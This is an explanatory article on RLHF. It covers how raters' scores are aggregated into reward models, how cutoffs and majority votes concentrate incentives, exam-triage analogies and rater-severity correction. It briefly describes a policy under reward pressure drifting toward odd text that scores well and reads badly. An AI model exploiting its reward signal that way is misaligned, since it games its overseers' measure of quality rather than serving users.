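# Turning many raters' scores into a training signal, and the incentives this creates

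## How raters' scores become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first train the model to continue whatever text it receives, which gives it wide knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions. RLHF is one of the later training stages that build this habit. People read a prompt (the user's request) with one or more answers, and record how good the answers are or which is better. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI established this approach with its InstructGPT models in 2022 and used nearly the same method for ChatGPT.

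The method suits tasks without an answer key. No program can settle which of two poems is better, for example, but most people can say which one they prefer, and they find that much easier than writing a better poem themselves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026) treats this difference in difficulty as a core reason preference data work so well.

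*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labellers, judge the answers. When several raters judge the same answers, an aggregation rule combines their judgements into one label or number. The labels train a reward model, which can score any answer, including those no person has read. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the language model using those scores.

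### The scales

A rater may score one answer by itself. The smallest scale has two values, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many chat products show beneath an answer. On Lambert's five-step scale, 1 means incorrect or unhelpful, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful. *HelpSteer* (2023), an early dataset of this kind, used a scale from 0 to 4. About 200 contractors in the United States rated the answers on several attributes, with written criteria for every level.

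Alternatively, the rater compares two answers to the same prompt. The simplest comparison is binary and records only which answer is better. Graded comparisons also record by how much. Some use five points with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight points and no tie, so the rater had to favor one answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used six grades, from −3 to +3 with no zero, and raters called one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other. They had a separate option for pairs in which neither answer was valid. Three to five people judged each pair, and each had to justify their choice in a sentence or two.

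Training relies mostly on comparisons between answers. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the data to a chosen and a rejected answer, which discards the strength of the preference, and keeps single-answer ratings as supplementary data. Ratings can also be turned into comparisons, as in the UltraFeedback dataset, where a highly rated answer was paired with a lower-rated one. Whichever scale a developer picks, it records an answer's latent, or underlying, quality in a handful of values.

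### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out one number. Developers usually make it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a score. The raters, however, have supplied comparisons, so nobody can simply show the network the right number for each answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

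P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns a gap of 0 into a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 into about 73 per cent and a gap of 3 into about 95 per cent. Adding ten to every answer's reward would not change the predicted choices, because they depend only on the gaps between rewards. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward.

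Training consists of choosing the network's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. For each comparison, the developers compute a loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the network gives both answers the same reward, 0.13 if it scores the chosen answer higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer higher by 2. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the whole dataset. Lambert notes that developers commonly make only one pass through the data, because further passes make the network fit the particular examples too closely.

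Suppose that five raters compare answers A and B on a scale from −3 to +3. Let positive numbers favour A (Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign). The raters give +3, +1, +1, −1 and −3. One finds A much better, two find it slightly better, one finds B slightly better and one finds B much better. If each judgement enters training as a binary comparison, A has three wins and B has two. Write d for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The total loss is then

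−3 ln σ(d) − 2 ln σ(−d)

and it is smallest where σ(d) = 3/5. Solving for d gives ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fitted rewards reproduce the split in the votes: a gap of 0.41 corresponds to a 60 per cent chance that the next rater will prefer A.

The gap of 0.41 assumes that the network can set the two rewards freely. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on thousands of other pairs will also raise or lower this gap. The figure also depends on keeping the votes separate. Had the developers first replaced the five votes with a single majority label, the network would have been trained on one comparison, which A won, and the loss would have kept falling however wide the gap became. The gap is also the same whether the raters disagreed through haste or because they wanted different things from an answer, since the Bradley-Terry model treats both as noise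 around one shared reward.

Real datasets often process the scores before any of this. Wang and colleagues discarded every item that even one rater had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining item, they kept the three scores that agreed most closely, dropped the item if those three still lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average to a whole number. They excluded items that rounded to zero from reward-model training. In the five scores above, two triples agree equally well: +3, +1, +1, whose average rounds to +2, and +1, +1, −1, whose average rounds to 0. How the software breaks the tie therefore determines whether the pair trains the model firmly in A's favour or is excluded from training.

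### From reward to a changed model

The last step uses reinforcement learning to change the language model's policy, which is its probability distribution over all possible answers to a given prompt. In each round, the language model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Each score, or reward, applies to the whole answer. In the running example, moving ten percentage points of probability from B to A would raise the policy's expected reward by about 0.04.

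Left to itself, this procedure goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people value, and a policy under enough pressure drifts towards odd text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the model they started with:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To estimate it, the software samples answers from the current policy and averages ln(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the policy now gives the answer and p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. An answer that has become twice as likely adds 0.69 to the average each time it turns up. One that has become a hundred times as likely adds 4.6. The developer sets β: a large value keeps the policy close to home, and a small one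 lets it chase reward. (The best policy under this trade-off has an exact form, in which reward reweights the starting model's probabilities.)

Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

### Who responds to the scores

Two parties respond to a scoring scheme, in very different ways, and one is the rater. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, recruited and managed by two outside firms. On average, an item included about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, so a rater had roughly a thousand words to read before checking any claims. The guidelines encouraged raters to search the internet and forbade them to use language models. Careful judgement therefore takes time, but a hurried guess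 produces a score that looks the same.

Buyers of such data know this, so they check. Coyne describes two common methods: comparing a rater's answers with "gold" labels that the designers wrote themselves, and measuring how often raters agree with one another. For *HelpSteer*, at least two people reviewed every annotation, on top of automated checks. Wang and colleagues removed under-performing raters as well as outlying scores. A contracted rater therefore has incentives in the ordinary sense. Effort costs something, pay and further work depend partly on the checks, and the rater can choose how much effort to make. (Users who press a thumbs-up button are raters too, but nobody pays them or checks them.)

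The other party is the policy, and here "incentive" is shorthand. A policy is not paid and need not want anything for training to work. An algorithm changes its parameters, and a larger difference in reward between two answers produces a stronger push towards the better-scoring one. Saying that a policy has an incentive to write long answers means only that, if longer answers score higher, training will make them more common. The shorthand is convenient but can mislead. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists and reinforcement-learning researchers mean different things by words such as "agent", "model" and "policy", and the same caution applies to "incentive".

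The marginal incentive can be defined for both raters and policies. It is the amount by which the expected payment or score rises for a small increase in effort or quality. For a rater, it might be the extra chance of passing a check that comes from reading both answers to the end. For a policy, it is the extra reward for a slightly better answer. Either can be large at one level of quality and close to zero at another, and a scheme that strongly rewards care from raters may still give the policy little extra reward for a better answer.

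### Human ratings in current practice

Human ratings are less central to training than they were when ChatGPT appeared. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of a larger process that also includes imitating good example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. He says most of the recent innovation has been in training with verifiable rewards. Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in the final training stage of its R1 reasoning model, which used both checkable problems and reward models trained on general preferences.

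Coyne, writing in the same year, still calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals and values. This is compatible with Lambert's description because Coyne is discussing how a model learns to behave acceptably, which still relies mainly on preferences, while Lambert covers everything that happens to a model after its initial training.

A language model that does the rating itself is a more direct rival to human raters, and it is much cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgements have high noise and low bias, and model judgements the reverse. Averaging over many raters reduces noise but not a shared bias, so some developers send the hard items to people and the rest to a model. Lambert says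 that cheap feedback has not replaced human data, and Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate answers despite having the strongest models. This suggests that people still add something, but it is unclear how much, because, as Lambert concedes, the balance between human and model judgements in the latest systems is unknown outside the companies that build them.

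Some of the newest work uses human comparisons to train models that write grading rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, often written by a language model, that another model uses to grade each answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports. The model earns reward for correct format, for quality as scored by a model judge, and for rubrics that rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected. Only the last reward rests directly on human judgement. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains both the rubric-writer and the judge on pairwise preferences, although the judge scores each answer separately. It rewards the judge for scoring the preferred answer higher, and the rubric-writer for criteria that lead the judge to do so. In systems like these, people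 may never compare the policy's own answers, but their preferences still help determine the criteria used to grade them.

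## Where a cutoff makes extra quality pay

Answers differ in quality by small degrees, but a thumbs-up button records only whether the rater approves. Each rater therefore has a cutoff, and improving an answer changes the rater's score only if it moves the answer past that cutoff. Raters are also inconsistent, and the same person may approve an answer in the morning and reject an equally good one in the afternoon. Because of this inconsistency, extra quality raises the chance of approval within a range around the cutoff and has almost no effect outside it.

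### One rater, one cutoff

Let q be the latent quality of an answer. The rater's impression is q plus a random error, which we can assume follows a normal distribution with mean zero and spread (standard deviation) s. The rater approves if the impression exceeds a cutoff c. The expected approval rate is then

P(approve) = Φ((q − c)/s)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. An answer exactly at the cutoff wins approval half the time. One lying s above it wins approval 84 per cent of the time, and one lying 2s above it 98 per cent.

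The marginal incentive is the slope of this curve:

slope = (1/s) × φ((q − c)/s), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π)

The function φ is the bell curve, and here it peaks at the cutoff. For s = 1, the slope is 0.40 at the cutoff, 0.24 one unit above or below it, and 0.05 two units away. Improving an answer by a tenth of a unit therefore raises its chance of approval by about four percentage points if the answer is at the cutoff, but by only about half a percentage point if it is two units away.

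The area under the bell is always 1 because the approval rate rises from 0 to 1 in total. More consistent raters make the bell taller and narrower. Halving s from 1 to 0.5 doubles the slope at the cutoff to 0.80 but cuts it to 0.0003 two units away. Doubling s from 1 to 2 lowers the slope at the cutoff to 0.20 but raises it to 0.12 two units away. At distance d from the cutoff, the slope is greatest when s equals d, so a very weak answer gains more from a small improvement when raters are somewhat inconsistent.

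Whether a policy faces this bell-shaped incentive depends on what the developer uses as the reward. If the reward is the predicted approval rate, it barely changes with quality where the approval curve is flat. A Bradley-Terry reward model instead outputs a number on the log-odds scale, which spreads out approval rates near 0 and 100 per cent. Approval rates of 50, 84 and 98 per cent become rewards of 0, 1.7 and 3.8, so the reward keeps rising with quality. But the estimate then depends on rare events. Three units above the cutoff, only about one rater in 740 disapproves, and few datasets contain enough ratings of similar answers to measure that.

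Pairwise comparisons also have a cutoff, but it varies because it is set by the quality of the rival answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small increase in an answer's reward raises its chance of winning most when the rival's reward is close to its own. The slope is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal, 0.20 when the gap is 1 and 0.10 when it is 2.

### Several cutoffs

A five-point scale has four cutoffs, and an answer gains one point for each cutoff that the rater's impression passes. Its expected score is therefore the lowest score plus the chances of passing each cutoff, and the slopes add up in the same way:

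slope = sum over all cutoffs cₖ of (1/s) × φ((q − cₖ)/s)

Statisticians call this model ordered probit and use it to estimate the cutoffs from people's scores. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, developed the counterpart for tests whose answers receive grades instead of just right or wrong. It is now called the graded response model.

With the four cutoffs at −3, −1, 1 and 3 and s = 1, the bells overlap so much that the slope stays between 0.45 and 0.51 from the lowest cutoff to the highest. A coarse scale with noisy raters can thus reward quality almost as evenly as a continuous one. With very consistent raters (s = 0.25), the reward is uneven. The slope is 1.6 at the two inner cutoffs and 0.001 halfway between them, so an answer that is safely a 3 but well short of a 4 gains almost nothing by improving slightly. Even with noisy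 raters (s = 1), the slope falls past the top cutoff, reaching 0.05 two units beyond it.

A score on a 1 to 5 scale can rise by four points, while a thumbs-up button's score can rise by only one. Dividing the five-point score by four makes the two comparable and reduces the scale's slope to about 0.12. A single cutoff at zero gives a slope more than three times as steep at the cutoff, but less than half as steep two units away. Adding cutoffs spreads a fixed amount of incentive over a wider range of quality.

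### Averaging approvals or taking a majority

If nine raters whose errors are independent judge each answer, a developer might use the share who approve as the score, or pass the answer only if at least five approve. The majority rule applies a second cutoff after counting the votes.

Averaging over more raters doesn't change how steeply the expected score rises with quality. Each rater approves with probability p = Φ((q − c)/s), so the expected share of approvals is also p for any number of raters. Adding raters makes the score less variable. At the cutoff, the standard deviation of the approval share is 0.50 with one rater and 0.17 with nine.

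Under the majority rule, one rater's vote matters only when the other eight split four against four. That happens with probability 70 × p⁴(1 − p)⁴, and any of the nine could be the deciding rater, so

slope of the majority rule = 630 × p⁴(1 − p)⁴ × slope of p

At the cutoff, the other eight raters split evenly 27 per cent of the time, and the slope is 0.98. One unit above the cutoff, they split evenly only 2 per cent of the time, and the slope is 0.05. An answer at that level already passes more than 99 per cent of the time, although about one rater in six dislikes it. Two units from the cutoff, the slope is about 0.00001.

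Larger panels concentrate the incentive even more tightly around the cutoff. With 25 raters, the slope of the majority rule is 1.6 at the cutoff and 0.0005 one unit away. With 101, it reaches 3.2 at the cutoff. The peak grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters, and the band in which extra quality noticeably affects the result narrows correspondingly. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If the same confident tone misleads every rater in the same way, nine raters are equivalent to one, and the slope at the cutoff falls back to 0.40.

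Raters also have different cutoffs. Suppose the developer draws new raters for every answer, and their cutoffs vary around c with a spread t. A strict rater affects the policy's reward in the same way as an unlucky error, so the effective spread grows from s to √(s² + t²). The slopes for s = 1 are as follows.

| Rule | At the cutoff | One unit away | Two units away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, same cutoff for all raters | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
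| Majority of nine, same cutoff | 0.98 | 0.05 | almost 0 |
| Average, cutoffs vary (t = 1) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Majority of nine, cutoffs vary (t = 1) | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.002 |

When raters disagree about standards, the reward rises more gradually with quality under both rules, so improvement is rewarded over a wider range. Under the majority rule, however, a large enough panel makes the reward rise steeply again around the median rater's cutoff. Training raters to apply one common standard and then taking a majority therefore narrows that range twice. This may suit a developer who wants to enforce a minimum standard, but it is a poor way to make good answers better. Rounding has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rounded the average of three graded scores, which introduced new cutoffs after the scores were combined.

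### Pupils near the pass mark

School exams offer a large natural test of whether people respond to such slopes. The United States' No Child Left Behind Act, in effect from 2002, judged schools by the percentage of pupils who reached a "proficient" score, and set sanctions, including closure, for schools that fell short. Andrew Ho, an educational measurement specialist, points out in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *growth and consequences* that this gave schools more incentive to help some pupils than others. By the arithmetic above, if an hour of tutoring raises every pupil's attainment by the same amount and the exam has a noise of s = 1, an hour spent on a pupil at the pass mark adds about seven times as much to the expected pass rate as an hour spent on a pupil two units below it.

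Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in the Chicago public schools. Chicago had already introduced a similar reform in 1996, and for each of the two reforms they compared pupils tested under the new rules with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the distribution, but not for the weakest pupils.

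This alone might mean only that the weakest pupils are harder to teach. The pass marks provide better evidence because their difficulty varied by grade and year. Neal and Schanzenbach's results suggest that the pupils who gained changed with that difficulty, as expected if teachers were focusing on pupils near the pass mark. Under the same kind of law, a harder standard would then shift the benefit from weaker pupils to stronger ones.

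*Study Finds No 'Educational Triage' Driven by NCLB* (Viadero, 2007) reports contrary evidence from Matthew Springer's analysis of three years of scores from 300,000 pupils in a western state. Springer looked for a disproportionate gain among pupils in the middle range and concluded that the evidence counted against the claim that schools were neglecting the rest. His sample was large, but it lacked a baseline from before the law. If schools had already shifted their attention when the data began, comparing later years with each other could miss the shift. Neal and Schanzenbach's design is better suited to detecting the change, though it covers only one city.

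The disagreement may also come partly from differences in how much pressure schools were under. *Study Finds 'Bubble Student' Triage a Gut Reaction to Rising Standards* (Sparks, 2012) describes University of North Carolina research that found the effect particularly in struggling schools and attributed it to strict accountability and rising state standards together, with neither enough alone. This makes sense because the law, much like the majority rule, used two cutoffs. A pupil had to pass, and then enough pupils in the school had to pass, so a school comfortably above the required percentage had little to gain from one more pupil passing.

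A cutoff can also change behaviour by giving teachers a convenient label. *Bright Lines, Big Effects* studies a period when schools temporarily lost access to pupils' test scores and proficiency labels. The loss had very similar effects on pupils who would just have passed and pupils who would just have failed. The bell curve also predicts that both groups should matter to a school, because it is symmetric. But the researchers also found that educators paid much less attention to other important information about pupils in years when they could see the label. Some of the apparently calculated response to incentives may therefore be a habit of sorting pupils by the most visible line.

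Pass rates are also a poor measure of progress, for the same reason they are an uneven incentive. Eduwonkette (2008), in *Why We Shouldn’t Rely on Passing Rates to Measure Academic Achievement*, noted that New York's average English score stayed at 661 from 2007 to 2008 while the share of proficient pupils rose from 68 to 71 per cent. In three grades the average rose by the same two points, about 0.05 standard deviations, but pass rates rose by very different amounts. If scores are normally distributed, raising every pupil's score by that much adds two percentage points to the pass rate when the cutoff is at the average, and 0.6 when it is 1.5 standard deviations below. Larger differences between grades mean that some pupils gained more than others.

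One remedy, which follows from adding up the bell curves, is to use more cutoffs. C-SAIL, a research centre on American school standards, recommended measuring schools with an index that has as many performance categories as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to the level they have reached.

### When coarse grades raise effort

So far, a cutoff has only moved a fixed amount of incentive from one level of quality to another. In several economic models, coarse scores can also increase total effort, but each model requires particular conditions.

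Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, study students who care mainly about their rank in the class. Exact marks may motivate such students badly if their abilities differ widely. For example, a strong student might score between 80 and 100 with work and between 70 and 80 without, while a weak student might score between 50 and 60 with work and between 40 and 50 without. If the teacher publishes exact marks, the strong student always comes first, so neither has any reason to work.

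Suppose the teacher now publishes only letter grades: A for 90 and above, B from 50 up to 90, and C below 50. Being ahead counts as +1, a tie as 0 and being behind as −1. If all scores within each range are equally likely, the strong student gets an A half the time by working. When the weak student works, the strong student would get a B and tie by slacking, so working raises the strong student's expected status from 0 to 0.5. When the strong student works, the weak student is always behind if they slack but ties half the time if they work, so working raises the weak student's expected status from −1 to −0.5. Both students now have a reason to work if the burden of the effort is less than 0.5 on the same scale.

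Lowering the bar for an A to 80 would spoil this. The strong student would earn an A every time by working, and the weak student could never catch up. Similarly, Dubey and Geanakoplos show in general that when abilities are disparate, the best absolute grading scheme is always coarse and awards fewer A's than there are top-quality students. For students of equal ability, the best scheme depends on how working changes the distribution of scores within each range.

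*Grading Exams* also proves that absolute grades motivate students better than grading on a curve, as long as their scores are independent. The choice may matter less in practice. *Does Relative Grading Help Male Students?* (Onderstal, Czibor and colleagues) compared the two systems in a large classroom experiment and found preparation and exam results largely unchanged, except among marginal students. This is roughly where the slope formula suggests an effect, but the experiment did not test coarse grades against exact marks.

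The case for coarse ratings does not depend on rank. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) considers people who know their own ability, choose the quality of their work, and receive whatever observers infer that quality to be worth. Suppose quality q costs q²/(2θ) for a person of ability θ. With exact reporting, the best choice is q = θ. With a pass/fail standard x, those who pass produce exactly x, so observers pay x for a pass and nothing for a fail. Passing is worthwhile as long as x is at most 2θ, so a well-placed cutoff can produce up to twice the quality that exact reporting would.

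People give up if reaching the standard isn't worth the effort to them. Take ten people, each of ability 1 or 2, and assume that anyone indifferent between meeting the standard and giving up meets it. If eight have ability 2, exact reporting yields an average quality of 1.8, while a standard of 4 yields 3.2 even though the two weaker people drop to zero. If only two have ability 2, exact reporting yields 1.2 and the same standard yields 0.8. A standard of 2, which everyone can meet, yields 2.0. Xiao's theorems follow this pattern. A demanding pass/fail test is optimal when higher abilities are more common than lower ones. When lower abilities are more common, the best deterministic scheme sets a standard that everyone reaches and reports exact quality above it.

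Xiao also finds that randomness in the rating can help when middling ability is scarce relative to high and low ability, though it cannot for many common distributions of ability. One example is a scheme that fails everyone below a standard. For those who meet the standard, it sometimes publishes their exact quality and otherwise announces only that they passed. Weaker people then work partly for the chance that observers will mistake them for stronger ones, and stronger people work partly to avoid being mistaken for weaker ones.

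These gains are consistent with the flat stretches of the slope formula, because a person who knows the standard can compare the total effort of reaching it with the total reward. A large improvement may therefore be worth making even where a small one earns nothing. Bonuses for raters who pass a quality check work this way, whereas pass/fail rewards in reinforcement learning act only through answers that the policy already produces some of the time. But the person must be able to reach the standard reliably. Xiao notes that the argument about pooled qualities fails once effort determines quality only probabilistically.

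Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, defend pass/fail grades on different grounds. Such grades can leave the public better informed than exact grades because more producers apply for them. A producer of middling quality may not apply for a certificate that would publish a score of 73 out of 100, but may apply for one that shows only the word "certified". The result requires applying to be voluntary, and it concerns how much the public learns, not how much effort producers make.

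Exact scores can regain their advantage when there is noise. Saeedi and Shourideh (2020), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, study people whose effort affects a noisy indicator of their work, and whose pay is the value that observers infer from the published rating. If more effort makes each higher result more likely relative to each lower one, full disclosure of the results produces the most effort. Merging two results into one grade gives both the same average pay, which removes the reward for reaching the higher one. An indicator equal to effort plus normal noise, like the rater's impression above, meets the condition.

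The conclusion changes when effort mainly affects extreme results. Suppose a project's result is equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 2, and extra effort lowers the chance of a 1 by ten percentage points, raising the chance of a 2 by six and of a 0 by four. If the rating reports results exactly, this effort raises expected pay by 0.02. If the rating merges the two lower results, observers pay 0.5 for either, and the same effort raises expected pay by 0.09. Saeedi and Shourideh find that merging poor results encourages risky work such as research, where effort can lead to failures as well as breakthroughs. For work like maintenance, where effort prevents extremes, the best rating merges the top results and reports the poor ones exactly.

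They also allow for window dressing, effort that raises the indicator without adding value. In that case, merging results at one end of the scale can be best even when both kinds of effort raise the indicator steadily. Which end to merge depends on where results are stronger evidence of window dressing than of real work, and on how hard each kind of effort is.

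## Combining raters who differ in severity and care

A rater's score depends on the answer, but also on how strict the rater is and how carefully they read. If all the raters are trying to judge the same quality, a developer can treat them as imperfect instruments, like a set of thermometers in which one reads two degrees low and another is erratic. With several scores for each answer, the developer can average out random errors and, given enough data on each rater, correct systematic ones. (Neither step resolves a conflict between raters who want different things from an answer.)

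### Four summaries of five scores

Take the five scores from the earlier example, +3, +1, +1, −1 and −3, where positive numbers favour answer A over answer B.

| Summary | Result | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | Which answer more raters preferred | The size of the majority and the strength of each preference |
| Vote share | 60% for A | How evenly the raters split | The strength of each preference |
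| Median | +1 | The middle rater's score | How far the other scores lie from it |
| Mean | +0.2 | The total strength on each side | How much the raters disagreed |

Three scores of +1 and two of −1 would also have a mean of +0.2, although those raters see only slight differences between the answers. The mean is also the most sensitive to a single extreme score. If the rater who gave +3 had given +1, the mean would have fallen to −0.2, favouring B, and the other three summaries would not have changed.

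How the scores are combined affects when a rater's care matters. Changing one of the five scores by a point always changes the mean by 0.2, but it can change the majority only when the vote is close.

The share of raters who vote for a label is often a poor estimate of the probability that the label is correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) reports an average gap of about 12 percentage points, across several groups of human-labelled datasets, between the confidence implied by majority votes and how often the winning label was correct. Raw vote shares give careless and careful raters equal weight, so a developer who wants better probabilities needs to know which errors each rater makes.

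### Estimating error rates without an answer key

If the developer knew the correct labels, counting each rater's errors would be easy. If the developer knew the error rates, they could weigh the votes and infer the labels. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate both together:

1. Give every item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they report each label when the true label is "good", and how often when it is "bad". These rates form the rater's confusion matrix.
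3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability that each item is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 multiplies the prior odds that an item is good by one ratio for each vote. The ratio is the chance that this rater would vote this way on a good item, divided by the chance that they would do so on a bad one. Suppose half of all answers are good. A careful rater approves 90 per cent of good answers and 10 per cent of bad ones, while two careless raters approve 60 and 40 per cent. The careful rater approves an answer and the other two reject it. The odds that it is good are

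(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

or an 80 per cent probability, although the majority rejected it.

Step 2 then uses such probabilities as fractional counts. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 of being good, and a rater approved the first and the third. The rater's estimated approval rate is (0.9 + 0.3)/2.1, or 57 per cent, for good answers, and (0.1 + 0.7)/1.9, or 42 per cent, for bad ones. Because these rates are close, the rater's votes will carry little weight in the next round.

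A full confusion matrix also shows which kinds of error a rater makes, which a single accuracy figure would hide. For example, a lenient rater might approve 95 per cent of good answers and 70 per cent of bad ones. Their approval multiplies the odds that an answer is good by only 1.4, but their rejection divides the odds by 6, so the developer should give very little weight to their approvals and much more to their rejections.

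The method needs enough raters. Two raters giving yes/no labels produce four combinations of votes, whose frequencies supply three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the share of good items and two error rates for each rater. Three raters supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to only two raters, both language-model classifiers. It starts the estimation from 400 items labelled by people and adds a mild prior assumption that each classifier is right more often than wrong. Without some information or assumption of this kind, reversing every label and treating every rater as worse than chance would fit the votes equally well.

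The method also assumes that, given the true label, raters make their errors independently. If the same fluent but false answer fools most of them, the method will treat their shared error as the truth and rate anyone who noticed the error as less accurate.

How much Dawid and Skene's method improves on majority voting depends on the kinds of errors raters make. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the two on simulated votes, with three, five or seven raters for each item. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often. The advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial raters, and grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. A simpler scheme that gave each rater one reliability weight barely improved on majority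 voting. A rater's weight rose with each agreement with the consensus, so experts and mediocre raters typically reached the same upper limit. But the simulated raters made independent errors, which favours Dawid and Skene's method.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) tests more directly whether identifying careful raters improves a language model. The experiment ranked users by estimated attentiveness, dropped the lowest fifth and trained a model on the remaining comparisons. When the compared answers came from a strong and a very weak model, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against a baseline from 58 to 64 per cent. When the two models were closer in strength, the rate rose from 60 to 64 per cent. When the same model wrote both answers, the rate stayed at 59 per cent, because inattentive users were much harder to identify. Perfect knowledge of who was attentive would have given 67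 per cent in all three cases.

### Correcting for a harsh rater

Dawid and Skene's method treats labels as unordered categories. On a five-point scale, each rater's confusion matrix has 20 free entries, and many raters score too few answers to estimate all 20. A severity model has fewer parameters to estimate because it assumes that a strict rater shifts every score in the same direction.

The many-facet Rasch model, which educational testers have used since the late 1980s, is the standard example. It describes how likely a rater is to give score k instead of the score just below it:

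ln(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here θ is the latent quality of the answer, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ the rater's severity and τₖ the cutoff between the two scores. Raising ρ by 1 has the same effect on the rater's scores as lowering θ by 1.

An example with a yes/no scale and one criterion shows how this can change a ranking. Set δ and τ to zero, so the log-odds of approval are θ − ρ. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers, all of similar quality. The lenient rater approves 73 and the harsh rater approves 27, so their log-odds of approval are about +1 and −1. If we set the quality of these answers, θ, to zero, the severity ρ is about −1 for the lenient rater and +1 for the harsh one.

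The lenient rater now judges system X and approves 73 per cent of its answers, while the harsh rater judges system Y and approves 50 per cent. X has the higher raw score, but Y is better after adjusting for severity. Adding each rater's severity to the log-odds of approval gives X a quality of 1 − 1 = 0 and Y a quality of 0 + 1 = 1. A rater of average severity would therefore approve 50 per cent of X's answers and 73 per cent of Y's.

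The correction depends on the 100 answers that both raters judged. Without them, nobody could tell whether Y was weak or its rater was harsh. Developers therefore need to plan the overlap between raters before collecting scores, even if only one rater will score most answers.

Raters can also differ in how far apart their cutoffs are. Suppose two raters score an answer of quality 2 on a three-point scale. A rater with cutoffs at −1 and +1 gives it the top score 72 per cent of the time. A rater with cutoffs at −3 and +3 gives it the top score only 27 per cent of the time, and usually gives it the middle score. Both have the same average severity, but the second avoids the ends of the scale, a habit testers call centrality.

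Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, fitted this model to data from OpenAI's early work on summarisation. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to news summaries from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article. They used seven-point scales for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Most raters had severity estimates near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also showed strong centrality.

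By average raw score, two models trained to imitate example summaries ranked above the best model trained with human feedback. After the correction, two human-feedback models took the top two places, above the human-written summaries. The raters who judged the larger of these two models were severe, and they included Rater 10.

This shows that a few raters can change which system appears best, but it does not establish that the new order is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a joint model. A Rasch scale has no natural zero, so quality estimates from separate fits are comparable only if the scales are linked. They call their results a proof of concept and did not train a reward model on the corrected scores.

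Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of severity. If a rater marks every answer down by ρ, the difference between their scores for answers A and B is (r(A) − ρ) − (r(B) − ρ), and ρ cancels. But raters can still differ in how large a gap they require before calling one answer "much better".

When raters score one answer at a time, differences in their severity are useful once the developer can estimate them. A harsh rater's approval is most useful for telling strong answers apart, and a lenient rater's approval is most useful for telling weak ones apart.

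### Learning how to combine graded scores

A neural network can also learn how to combine the scores. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) found in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* that whether this beats averaging depends on how many points the scale has.

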